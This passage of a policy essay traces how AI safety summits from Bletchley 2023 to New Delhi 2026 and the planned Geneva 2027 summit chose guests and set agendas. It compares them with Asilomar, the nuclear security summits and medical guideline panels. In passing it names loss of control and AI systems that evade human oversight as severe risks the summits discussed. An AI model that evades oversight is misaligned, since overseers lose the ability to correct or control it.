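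The government seems to have settled the guest list and the scope at about the same time. It published five objectives for the summit on 4 September 2023. By 7 September it had invited six of the 27 EU members, UKTN reported, and the final list has the same six. The government published the detailed scope later that month.

### Where the word "frontier" came from

The UK government limited the summit mainly to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and concentrated on the risks of misuse, for example in biological or cyber-attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It said that misinformation, bias and mass automation also mattered, but that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them.

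Companies had influenced this scope before the summit began. In July 2023 four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that used "frontier" for models more capable than the best existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the term's meaning kept changing and that it would exempt existing models from regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

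The government's definition is close to the companies' wording, but it covers models that "match or exceed" today's best, which partly answers Strait. The companies would probably have had this influence even if none of them had attended, because civil servants can pick up an industry's vocabulary without inviting it to a meeting.

### Critics outside and inside

On 30 October the organisers of an open letter to Sunak announced that more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners had signed it. The signatories included Amnesty International, the AFL-CIO (the largest American union federation) and its British counterpart, the TUC, which helped coordinate the letter. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Cantwell-Corn quotes their complaint that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". They also thought the summit focused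 too much on remote risks from systems whose makers were trying to shape the rules.

Some critics did attend. Twelve civil society participants (seven organisations and five individuals) called for enforceable rules in a joint statement, which appears in the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*. They called themselves "a limited few" and said they could not speak for everyone AI affected.

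On the first day, participants split into eight roundtables. Four covered the risks of misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of control, and AI's effects on society. The other four considered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The table compares the critics' demands with the conclusions in the overall summary and with those of the roundtables in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Each chair had discussed their roundtable's conclusions with officials.

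| Subject | What critics asked for | What the summaries contain |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Action on dismissal by algorithm, and an equal seat for those affected (open letter) | Skills and education, but no conclusion on dismissal or management by algorithm |
| Rights and bias | Action on unfair profiling (open letter); enforcement of existing laws (attendees) | A warning that societal risks threaten democracy, human rights and equality; better use of existing rules |
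| Surveillance | Action on biometric surveillance and predictive policing (open letter) | No conclusion on either |
| Corporate power | Less power for a handful of companies (open letter) | A warning about the concentration of power seen with the internet |
| Testing | Laws requiring independent tests at every stage (attendees) | Government-led tests with the companies' agreement |
| Liability | Redress and legal liability when things go wrong (attendees) | A need to clarify how existing liability rules apply |
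| Binding rules | Enforceable mandates in place of voluntary measures (attendees) | A suggestion that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course" |

The summit spent more time on the critics' subjects than planned in the September scope. The roundtable on society used the strongest language, calling the risks "an existential threat to democracy" in its conclusions. Its chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, was one of the twelve people who signed the attendees' statement. On the second day, some ministers also raised deepfakes and disinformation in coming elections, according to the UK government.

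The UK government had originally left both bias and automation to other forums. Participants discussed bias, which several of them had spent years studying. They apparently said little about algorithms that fire people, and nobody from a union was there to raise the subject. This suggests that the guest list mattered, but the comparison is imperfect because the programme the government published on 16 October, two weeks before the open letter, had already put bias back on the agenda and had no equivalent item on work.

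### The second day, with and without China

On the second day Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met other ministers. Sunak's group agreed a plan for testing new AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies that took part: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Four of these (Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, OpenAI and xAI) had founders who were in Puerto Rico in 2015. Representatives of civil society also joined the day's discussions, but *Safety Testing* does not name any.

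The governments planned to invest in their own ability to test AI. They also recognised a role in making sure outsiders tested frontier models before and after release, and planned to share the results where they safely could. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging their own models. Most of the government promises came with a qualification such as "depending on their circumstances", and the statement set no penalty for a company that refused.

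The governments in the statement were those of the G7 group of rich democracies, the European Union, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, nine countries at Bletchley did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Their presence made the summit broader than those groups, but none of them was part of the testing agreement.

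China's position was the most awkward. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session, and his delegation asked for developing countries to have more representation in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). He did not appear at any public event the next day, and Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants. His ministry later said he had attended a ministerial meeting that day (Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also reports that he attended the closed meetings of government leaders.

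China may have been at the smaller group's meeting, but it was not part of the group's agreement, and the Chinese ministry would not say why. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said the day before that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. There was also a practical obstacle, since the tests were to cover national security risks and governments would share some of the results. The United States was unlikely to share such results with China.

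At the Bletchley summit, Britain let China speak and sign on the first day, when governments agreed on the general nature of the risks, but gave it no part in the more practical agreement on the second. Hosts of the nuclear security summits had similarly used "gift baskets", joint pledges by groups of willing states, to go ahead without the rest.

### The case for a small list

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the Bletchley Declaration the first international statement about the nature of AI risks. He said every country at the summit had signed it, including the United States and China. A week earlier, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, had defended inviting China, saying that a serious strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers. The government also held four official events before the summit with the Royal Society, the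 British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, to hear from more people than a small, focused meeting allowed.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the Bletchley summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that the alternative to Bletchley was no summit, rather than a better one. He thought that no rules could be called global without China's signature, and that excluding China would not have slowed its work on AI. But he admitted that the declaration and the testing agreement lacked detail, and he expected India, Brazil and Nigeria to demand a greater say.

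This defence justifies the choice of countries better than the choice of organisations. Only governments signed the declaration, so a trade unionist could not have blocked it, and it is hard to see why one more seat for civil society would have deterred China.

The narrow subject probably did help. The open letter had criticised authoritarian biometric surveillance, and Martin called the misuse of surveillance technology in China horrific. A joint text with China about surveillance would have been much harder to write than one about biological attacks, which no government present would openly support. But the narrow subject also meant that the declaration could not deal directly with some of the things governments themselves do with AI.

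### A pause, licences and liability

The most far-reaching measures were voluntary safety policies and government testing institutes, and most of that work began before the guests arrived. In his speech on 26 October, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The next day, seven companies published their safety policies. The United States announced its own institute during the summit, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* calls the two institutes one of the major tangible outcomes. It adds that Britain had considerable freedom to set an agenda that suited its national aims.

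A pause had less official support. A week before the summit, the Guardian reported that Sunak had declined to back one (*Sunak announces UK AI safety institute but declines to support moratorium*, 2023). Even so, participants in the roundtable on loss of control, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, said in their published conclusions that it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some aspects of frontier AI development while safety research continued. The British government did not include a pause among the eight more ambitious policies it listed for future summits to discuss.

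Similarly, the government had named licensing as a subject for the roundtable on national policy, but that roundtable's published conclusions do not mention it. According to the overall summary, some participants suggested something close to licensing, in which governments might presume certain models dangerous until someone had proved them safe, and each model would have to pass through "gates" before release. This idea made the list for future summits, along with giving voluntary commitments a legal footing and testing models early in their training. The only mention of liability was the brief one in the roundtable on society.

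Sunak's purpose as convener explains most of this result. Before the meeting, he had announced that he preferred testing to early regulation, and he chose whom to meet on the second day. The companies also had good reasons to prefer promises to laws, and they made up about half of the participants named in the testing statement, but they did not all want the same thing. Meta, for instance, sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to argue for a more optimistic view of the technology. Martin writes that alarm about extinction dominated only some of the discussions.

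The companies' presence mattered more because they controlled access to their models. Without a law requiring access, an institute can test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission. Sunak said that companies had trusted Britain with "privileged access to their models". A government that has chosen not to regulate therefore has to invite the companies, which gives it a reason to discuss measures they will accept.

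The first day's participants raised stricter measures but could not make the government adopt them or put them in the second day's statement. The case for a pause was therefore heard at Bletchley, unlike the open letter of 1975 at Asilomar, but no decision was made on it.

### Sixteen companies in Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty-seven countries agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The hosts also gave more attention to innovation and inclusion, so the scope was already wider than at Bletchley.

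The main result of the Seoul summit was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris, explaining how it would assess severe risks, when it would consider a risk intolerable, and how it would keep its models' risks below that threshold. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do this.

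That last promise is a kind of pause, but a much narrower one than the open letter of March 2023 called for, because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it. The commitments give nobody outside the company the power to order it to stop. Both Sunak and the twelve critics at Bletchley had warned against letting companies assess themselves, but the Seoul commitments left much of the assessment to the companies.

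About a dozen companies had published frameworks by the spring of 2025, but several signatories had missed the deadline. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) is nevertheless positive about the results. It argues that the summits strengthened the position of safety teams inside companies, and that the commitments gave other schemes, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, something to build on. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo, and two of its 30 authors worked for Google DeepMind, so it is not a detached assessment. But the European example is a good one, because the code helps companies comply with a binding law. A voluntary promise had become a starting point for regulation, as some participants at Bletchley had wanted.

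The testing institutes also survived, though Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of theirs in 2025. By early that year, nine countries and the European Union had formed a network of these institutes. Of the nine countries, all but Kenya had been in Sunak's group on the second day at Bletchley. China was not a member, and Velasco and colleagues warned that if the summits relied too heavily on the network, China might feel excluded and lose interest in taking part.

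## Paris, New Delhi and the wider AI meetings, 2025 to 2026

The next summit after Seoul took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France named it the AI Action Summit and gave severe risks a small part of the programme. A year later, governments at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "risk". Attendance grew from about 150 people at Bletchley to several hundred thousand in New Delhi, but the order of events mostly doesn't support the conclusion that the longer guest list pushed safety off the agenda.

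### Five themes in Paris

France organised the preparations around five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Work had barely appeared in the Bletchley conclusions but now had its own theme. France grouped severe risks with more everyday worries, such as misleading content, under trust in AI.

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at the Paris summit at more than 1,000. France set up a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these bodies had "variable impact" and that access to the main summit was limited. Someone could therefore help prepare a theme but be absent when leaders discussed it.

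About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain did not. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against heavy regulation. The British government objected on different grounds, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security.

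Catastrophic risk was mainly a side topic in Paris. The first full International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, came out less than two weeks before the summit. The signatories of the Paris statement praised the two earlier summits' work on safety and noted the promises companies had made there, but the only specific risk they agreed in that passage to keep working on was the risk to reliable information. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to give more attention to security risks.

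### Who could enter in New Delhi

The Indian government advertised its summit as open to the public. "This is not a closed room conversation," the Press Information Bureau (2026) wrote of the event, which filled ten exhibition halls for most of a week. Anyone could get in by registering on an app or scanning a code at the entrance, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology, said the exhibition had drawn more than 500,000 visitors, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). NeGD, the government's digital services division, later put the figure at about 600,000 in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The two figures are compatible because the exhibition stayed open for another day after Vaishnaw spoke. Neither is comparable with the 1,000 in Paris or the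 150 at Bletchley, because the New Delhi figures count students who walked round the stands as well as ministers. The number of countries is a better measure of how far the summit itself had widened. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) puts it at about 118, compared with 28 at Bletchley, including the host.

Access also depended on the day.

| Date in February 2026 | Who could enter |
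|---|---|
| 16 | Restricted entry; Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the exhibition in the evening |
| 17 | Anyone who registered |
| 18 | Registered delegates, who had to leave the convention area by 4.30 pm; the exhibition stayed open until 8 pm |
| 19 | Invited dignitaries, official delegates and accredited journalists |
| 20 | Registered delegates |
| 21 | The public, for an extra day of the exhibition |

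Delegates had to leave early on 18 February because Modi was giving a dinner for state guests and business leaders, according to The Tribune's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Panda's *AI Impact Expo shut to public on Feb 19* (2026) reported that the expo was closed to the public the next day, which is also the date on the governments' declaration. Hickok and colleagues write that civil society could not attend that day, when Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. They had run a side event for more than 400 people and praised the organisers for admitting so many groups to the wider programme, but they wrote that "the contours of inclusion weren't negotiated; they were granted."

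Officials said the restrictions were due to the movements of important guests. Security is a good reason to keep half a million people away from heads of state, but it does not explain why company executives could get through the checks when a few representatives of charities or unions could not.

However, a seat on the 19th would not have given anyone a say in the declaration. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that the Council's secretariat sent to European governments on 10 February, six days before the summit opened. Apart from corrections to grammar and spelling, it is almost word for word the text that governments endorsed. The word "revised" in the cover note shows that there had been at least one earlier version, and governments had probably commented on it. Anyone who wanted to change the declaration had to do so before the 10 February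 draft, through a government or one of the working groups that India had set up.

### Eighty-nine countries, twelve of them African

Newspapers reported different totals for the number of endorsers, mainly because governments were still joining. On 20 February Vaishnaw spoke of 70 countries, according to Daily Excelsior's *India AI Summit draws USD 250 bn infra commitments*. A day later there were 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported a total of 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. This final total consists of 89 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. A list on an Indian embassy's website has only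 87 countries because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

Twelve of the 89 are African. Nalwoga counts 11 in *India AI Impact Summit*, and complains that a summit meant to bring developing countries together heard little from Africa. Only two African heads of state came, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Nalwoga writes that the organisers largely sidelined African campaigners, academics and business leaders.

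Africa's share of the endorsers had hardly risen since Bletchley, where three of the 28 governments were African. One of those three, Nigeria, did not endorse the Delhi text. Nalwoga suggests that India consulted African governments too little or that the declaration did not match their priorities, but also mentions a lack of travel money and poor coordination at home.

African governments are evidently willing to endorse declarations about AI. In April 2025 Rwanda and the World Economic Forum held a summit in Africa for more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed its declaration. The summit dealt with jobs for Africans and included a proposal for a $60 billion fund, so governments had more to gain from it.

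Okolo and Raji argue that developing countries should help originate agreements, not just sign them. India originated the Delhi text, and Rwanda helped lead the working group on skills. But one developing country's government can't speak for all the others, and helping to draft an agreement does not guarantee that a government will sign it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, but by July 2025 none had signed it.

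### 793 events and a rough count of words

The day before the summit opened, Apar Gupta, founder of the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, published an analysis of the programme's 793 public events, *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026). He found that central and state government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent. That leaves about 200 events for everybody else, which is still far more than the eight roundtables on the first day at Bletchley.

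Gupta was more concerned about rank. Chief executives had a roundtable and leaders had a plenary, but unions, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no equivalent. He also noted that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "productivity" appeared throughout the agenda, while "human rights", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries.

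Gupta calls this a "rough keyword analysis" and gives no counts. Titles are a poor guide to content, since a panel on trusted AI could easily spend its hour on discrimination. Gupta was also a declared opponent of the government's digital policies, and he wrote before the sessions took place. The declaration offers him some support, since the phrase "human rights" does not appear there either. His list of missing words does not include "safety" or "catastrophe", so the analysis is evidence about rights and accountability, not about severe risks.

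Few Indian civil society groups took part, according to Gupta, who connects this with the shrinking room in India for organisations that work on human rights. If he is right, an open invitation would not have been enough, because groups that fear their government may stay away from a meeting they are free to attend. The dates kept others away. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, complained that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

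### From "catastrophic" to "potential security aspects"

The summit declarations are the best evidence of how the subject changed. At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and praised AI's "enormous global opportunities" in the same text. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes both phrases. Later summits all repeated the praise but dropped the warning.

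| Summit | Severe risks in the governments' text | Response to risk in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental, with particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation | Shared scientific understanding; national policies based on risk |
| Seoul, 2024 | Help with biological or chemical weapons; systems that evade human oversight | Work on thresholds beyond which a risk would be severe |
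| Paris, 2025 | No passage on catastrophic harm | Praise for earlier work on safety; further work on risks to reliable information |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None; only "potential security aspects" that need more study | "Industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and a shared collection of tools and tests |

The Seoul entry comes from the ministers' statement. In the Delhi text, "voluntary" appears ten times, and neither "safety" nor "harm" appears. Its main subjects are access to computing, economic growth, skills, science and energy use. These matter a great deal to countries that cannot afford their own data centres, and the Bletchley declaration offered them much less.

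### More guests, a different host or a different president

Natorski argues that governments still decide the agenda and the text of AI agreements, however many other groups they invite. The Delhi draft fits this view, since it was ready before the crowds arrived at the summit and they could not have changed it. The campaigners admitted to Paris and New Delhi did not get what they wanted either. They asked for human rights, accountability and protection for workers, but the declaration leaves out human rights as well as warnings about catastrophe, which suggests that the campaigners had not taken over the agenda.

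The additional governments might have had more effect than the additional campaigners, but 26 of the 28 governments present at Bletchley also endorsed the Delhi declaration. Only Nigeria and Türkiye did not. Most of the states that had signed a warning about catastrophe therefore signed a text without one 27 months later. Some of the other 63 signatories might have disliked such a warning, but they could have declined to sign.

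The host's priorities explain more. The summits have no secretariat and no agreed rules, as Hickok and colleagues point out, so each host can start almost from scratch. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* finds that each summit reflected its host: existential risk in Britain, innovation and security in South Korea, economic and social effects in France, and development and inclusion in India. India's priorities were plain at the time, though such patterns are easy to find in hindsight. Vaishnaw called the summit a grand success and announced more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment, and Gupta noticed that the programme constantly presented the event as part of Modi's vision.

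Alanoca and Okolo give more weight to the US government. In their account, President Trump's first hundred days defined the Paris summit, with enthusiasm for deregulation and hostility to talk of safety. This explains Vance's speech and the missing American signature well, but it cannot explain why the subject began to change. South Korea and Britain had already added innovation and inclusion to the agenda in May 2024, and France had announced its five themes while Joe Biden was still president.

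The change of American president may have mattered more in New Delhi than it had a year earlier in Paris. The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi. An Indian official who wanted that signature had good reason to leave out anything that sounded like the Bletchley declaration, even without a request from Washington. This would be another case of the "rule of anticipated reactions", but it is a guess, since India had its own reasons to prefer development. Most likely, the hosts changed the subject and the American government then made it harder for anyone to change it back. The longer guest list was probably the least important factor.

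### Experts chosen by governments

Governments may also have felt less need to discuss severe risks at the summits because another group was already studying them for the International AI Safety Report. The British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, and he leads the independent researchers who write it. About 30 governments, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated someone to an advisory panel that comments on the drafts, but the writers decide on the content.

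The experts are chosen narrowly, and their subject has stayed narrow too. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 shortly before the Delhi summit, again dealt with the risks of general-purpose AI. The Delhi declaration does not mention the report. The arrangement kept the experts' subject the same when the host changed, but it gave them no way to make ministers discuss their findings.

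In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve as individuals rather than as delegates. The Secretary-General runs an open call for candidates and proposes a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Unlike the researchers Bengio chooses himself, the panel's members need the approval of a majority of the world's governments. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, but neither had a veto.

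The resolution that set up the panel covers AI's opportunities and effects as well as its risks, but excludes military uses. Nalwoga sees the first annual report, due in July 2026, as a test of whether African priorities get proper attention. Because the panel has 40 seats and a rule about nationality, Africa can count on a larger share of the members than it has had at most of the summits' smaller meetings. The panel may have less time for extreme risks than Bengio's group, because it has to cover so much else.

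### Thousands of people in Geneva, sixteen signatures in Paris

The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every UN member state and to companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part. That was a wider range of countries than at any of the AI summits.

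Speaking for about 40 countries, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats. Governments had found surveillance too awkward to include in the joint conclusions at Bletchley. A speaker at the Dialogue could raise it because the other governments did not have to agree with him, but that also meant they did not have to act on it. Rösti also asked for processes that truly included groups outside government, and said the United Nations should set an example in its own work. Some governments evidently thought that these groups had too small a role even at this meeting.

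Four months later France tried a much smaller initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

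The Paris Call resembles the gift baskets of the nuclear security summits, except that companies signed it alongside governments. It also provides the closest example in the series of one convener trying two different guest lists. In February 2025 France gathered more than 1,000 people, and about 60 signatories endorsed a statement that had little on severe risks. In November 2026 it gathered 16 signatories for the Paris Call, which dealt only with safety.

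The same American president was in office on both occasions, so his government did not prevent a return to the subject of safety, at least among those willing to go ahead without it. But France had changed the scope as well as the list, and AI had become far more capable in the 21 months between. The signatories presumably joined because they already accepted the subject, so the list looks more like a result of France's new purpose than a cause of it.

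### Preparing for the 2027 summit

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Unlike earlier summits, it has no theme in its title. Officials told the news site ThePrint that they had chosen the name "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026).

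Preparations for the 2027 Geneva AI summit began with a fairly small workshop in Zurich, which the foundation ICT4Peace held at the Swiss government's request. Forty people from government, business, universities and civil society discussed the summit's aims and possible results (ICT4Peace, 2026). Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* adds that the workshop, on 1 April 2026, was by invitation only, but that anyone could submit written suggestions. The organisers sent the government a report on the workshop and the suggestions.

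In August the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, settled on two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for everyone, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Safety is therefore back in the official scope, but it is listed second, in a phrase broad enough to cover anything from a faulty medical chatbot to a biological attack. The government heard from outsiders before it fixed the scope, whereas in New Delhi the scope was fixed before most of the visitors were heard.

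The Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event of the 2027 Geneva AI Summit will cost 6 million Swiss francs, and promises that sponsors will have no influence over its direction, agenda or political results (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN particle physics laboratory until 2025, as its delegate. She will help shape the summit's focus and bring in senior participants, so she has some influence over both the agenda and the guest list. A series of "Road to Geneva" meetings will be open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office.

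Open preparatory meetings help people who can get to them, but Geneva is one of the most expensive cities in the world. Alanoca and Okolo want the hosts to support participants who would struggle with the cost or the visa. Hickok and colleagues fear that fewer researchers and campaigners from developing countries will come than went to New Delhi. They would also like governments, companies and civil society to deliberate in the same sessions, and hosts to publish how they turn outside suggestions into results. Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the next summit, in 2028. Even if Switzerland adopts all these proposals, no rule obliges the Emirates to keep the Swiss agenda or the Swiss way of choosing guests.

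## Does the guest list decide the agenda?

The table below compares ten meetings or series of meetings. The last column is relevant to the rival explanation, that the convener's purpose determines both the scope and the guest list. If the convener set the scope before inviting anyone, the guests cannot have set it.

| Meeting | Who chose, and by what rule | Who was missing | Left out of scope | Measure that won | Scope fixed before the invitations? |
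|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Paul Berg's committee: researchers in the field and experts on its hazards | Radical critics, spokespeople for technicians and neighbours | Weapons, human genetic engineering, whether to do the research | Containment matched to the hazard | Yes |
| Cambridge review board, 1976 | The city manager: residents from different walks of life | Molecular biologists, except as witnesses | "Philosophical issues" | Federal rules plus health monitoring and a city committee | Unclear |
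| Nuclear security summits, 2010–16 | Host governments: a mix of regions and nuclear programmes | About 140 states, including Iran and North Korea | Disarmament, the spread of weapons to more states | Promises to guard or remove civilian material | Apparently |
| WHO bird flu meeting, 2012 | The WHO: people with direct involvement or knowledge | Nearly all specialists in weapons, ethics and laboratory safety | Wider social concerns | Full publication after a delay | Probably |
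| Gain-of-function review, 2014–16 | US officials and the National Academies: a standing board and invited speakers | Spokespeople for laboratory workers | Farm animals and food | Review of risky proposals before funding | Yes, for the speakers |
| Mirror bacteria group, 2022–24 | Its first members: specialists they knew in several fields | Specialists in ethics and law, as far as its stated expertise shows | Nothing stated | Advice not to create mirror bacteria | Yes |
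| Bletchley Park, 2023 | The British government: selected states, AI companies, researchers and charities | Trade unions | Bias and mass automation, at first | Government testing with the companies' consent | At about the same time |
| Asilomar anniversary, 2025 | The organisers: invitation and application | Some critics who applied | Human genetic engineering | No single measure; 27 statements | Unclear |
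| Paris, 2025 | The French government: working groups and a larger summit | Some outside groups, from the main summit | Nothing formally | Further work on risks to reliable information | Probably |
| New Delhi, 2026 | The Indian government: open registration, with one day by invitation | Civil society, on the leaders' day | Nothing formally | Voluntary measures by industry | The text was ready before the summit opened |

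### The scope usually came first

The guests as a whole did not clearly set the scope of any of these meetings, and in most cases the convener seems to have set it first. This favours the rival explanation, at least for the outer limits of each agenda. At Asilomar, for example, Baltimore would have ruled out discussion of weapons whoever was in the audience.

But the people who write the scope are also chosen by someone. Eleven biologists signed the letter that made hazard the subject in 1974. AI companies were using the word "frontier" before the British government organized a summit around it. In both cases a smaller, earlier group had already influenced the agenda, so comparing the final guest list with the final agenda will miss part of the effect of selection.

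The NSABB is a rare case because its members already had their seats when the bird flu papers arrived. Its membership hardly changed before it reversed its advice, but officials had chosen the speakers for the March 2012 meeting, and those speakers were a kind of guest list too.

Russia's absence from the last nuclear summit was the clearest example of a guest-list change that the convener did not choose. The agenda hardly changed, but that is weak evidence against the idea that guest lists shape agendas, because other nuclear-armed states still attended.

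### Two medical panels with the same data

In some cases, two groups that were chosen differently considered nearly the same question. Cambridge residents agreed with the biologists that recombinant DNA research could go ahead, but wanted more protection for workers and neighbours. Synthetic biologists liked the idea of mirror bacteria in 2019, and a group that included immunologists advised against them in 2024. In both cases the second group also had more information, so the effect of membership is hard to isolate.

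A cleaner comparison comes from medicine, where professional societies regularly ask panels to read the evidence on a disease and write recommendations for doctors. *Patient Engagement and Multidisciplinary Involvement Has an Impact on Clinical Guideline Development* (Moayyedi, Marsiglio and colleagues, 2019) compared a Canadian and an American panel on irritable bowel syndrome, a common gut disorder. The panels met within a week of each other and used the same method to reach consensus. Paul Moayyedi advised both on method, gave them identical reviews of the evidence and told neither what the other had discussed.

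The American panel consisted of ten gastroenterologists. The Canadian panel had six, along with two general practitioners, a psychologist, a psychiatrist, a patient and Moayyedi.

| Result | Statements |
|---|---|
| Same or similar recommendation | 14 |
| Different conclusions | 1 |
| Only the Canadian panel addressed the subject | 10 |
| Only the American panel addressed the subject | 5 |

The panels almost always agreed when they considered the same treatment, but half of the 30 statements were about something only one panel had considered. If that is typical, changing who is invited affects a group's agenda much more than its conclusions.

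The panels' membership does not explain all of the difference. Each list included one drug that was unavailable in the other country. Six of the ten extra Canadian subjects were diagnostic tests, such as colonoscopy, which could reflect a single early decision to cover diagnosis. Different societies convened the panels, perhaps for different purposes. But each society let a core group of participants choose the subjects, and the Canadian core group included the patient's and psychiatric views.

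The two panels disagreed only about rifaximin, an antibiotic. The Americans gave it a conditional recommendation for patients without constipation, while the Canadians made no recommendation for or against it. Both panels worried about its modest benefit, its price and antibiotic resistance. The patient on the Canadian panel, Megan Marsiglio, added that people associate antibiotics with infection, so a prescription would suggest to patients that they had an infectious disease. The general practitioners shared her concern, which nobody raised on the American panel.

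Marsiglio and Moayyedi both helped write the comparison and had some reason to want a mixed panel to look worthwhile. They also admit that the comparison covers only one disease and two groups, and that nobody knows which guideline is better.

Broader reviews support them on the main point. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) cites a systematic review that found 22 studies of how panel members' specialty or profession affected their judgement. People who performed a procedure tended to consider it appropriate in more situations than people who did not. In all five studies that compared single-discipline panels with mixed ones, the mixed panels were more conservative. These studies cannot easily separate self-interest from knowledge, since a surgeon who recommends surgery may be protecting an income or may have seen more operations succeed.

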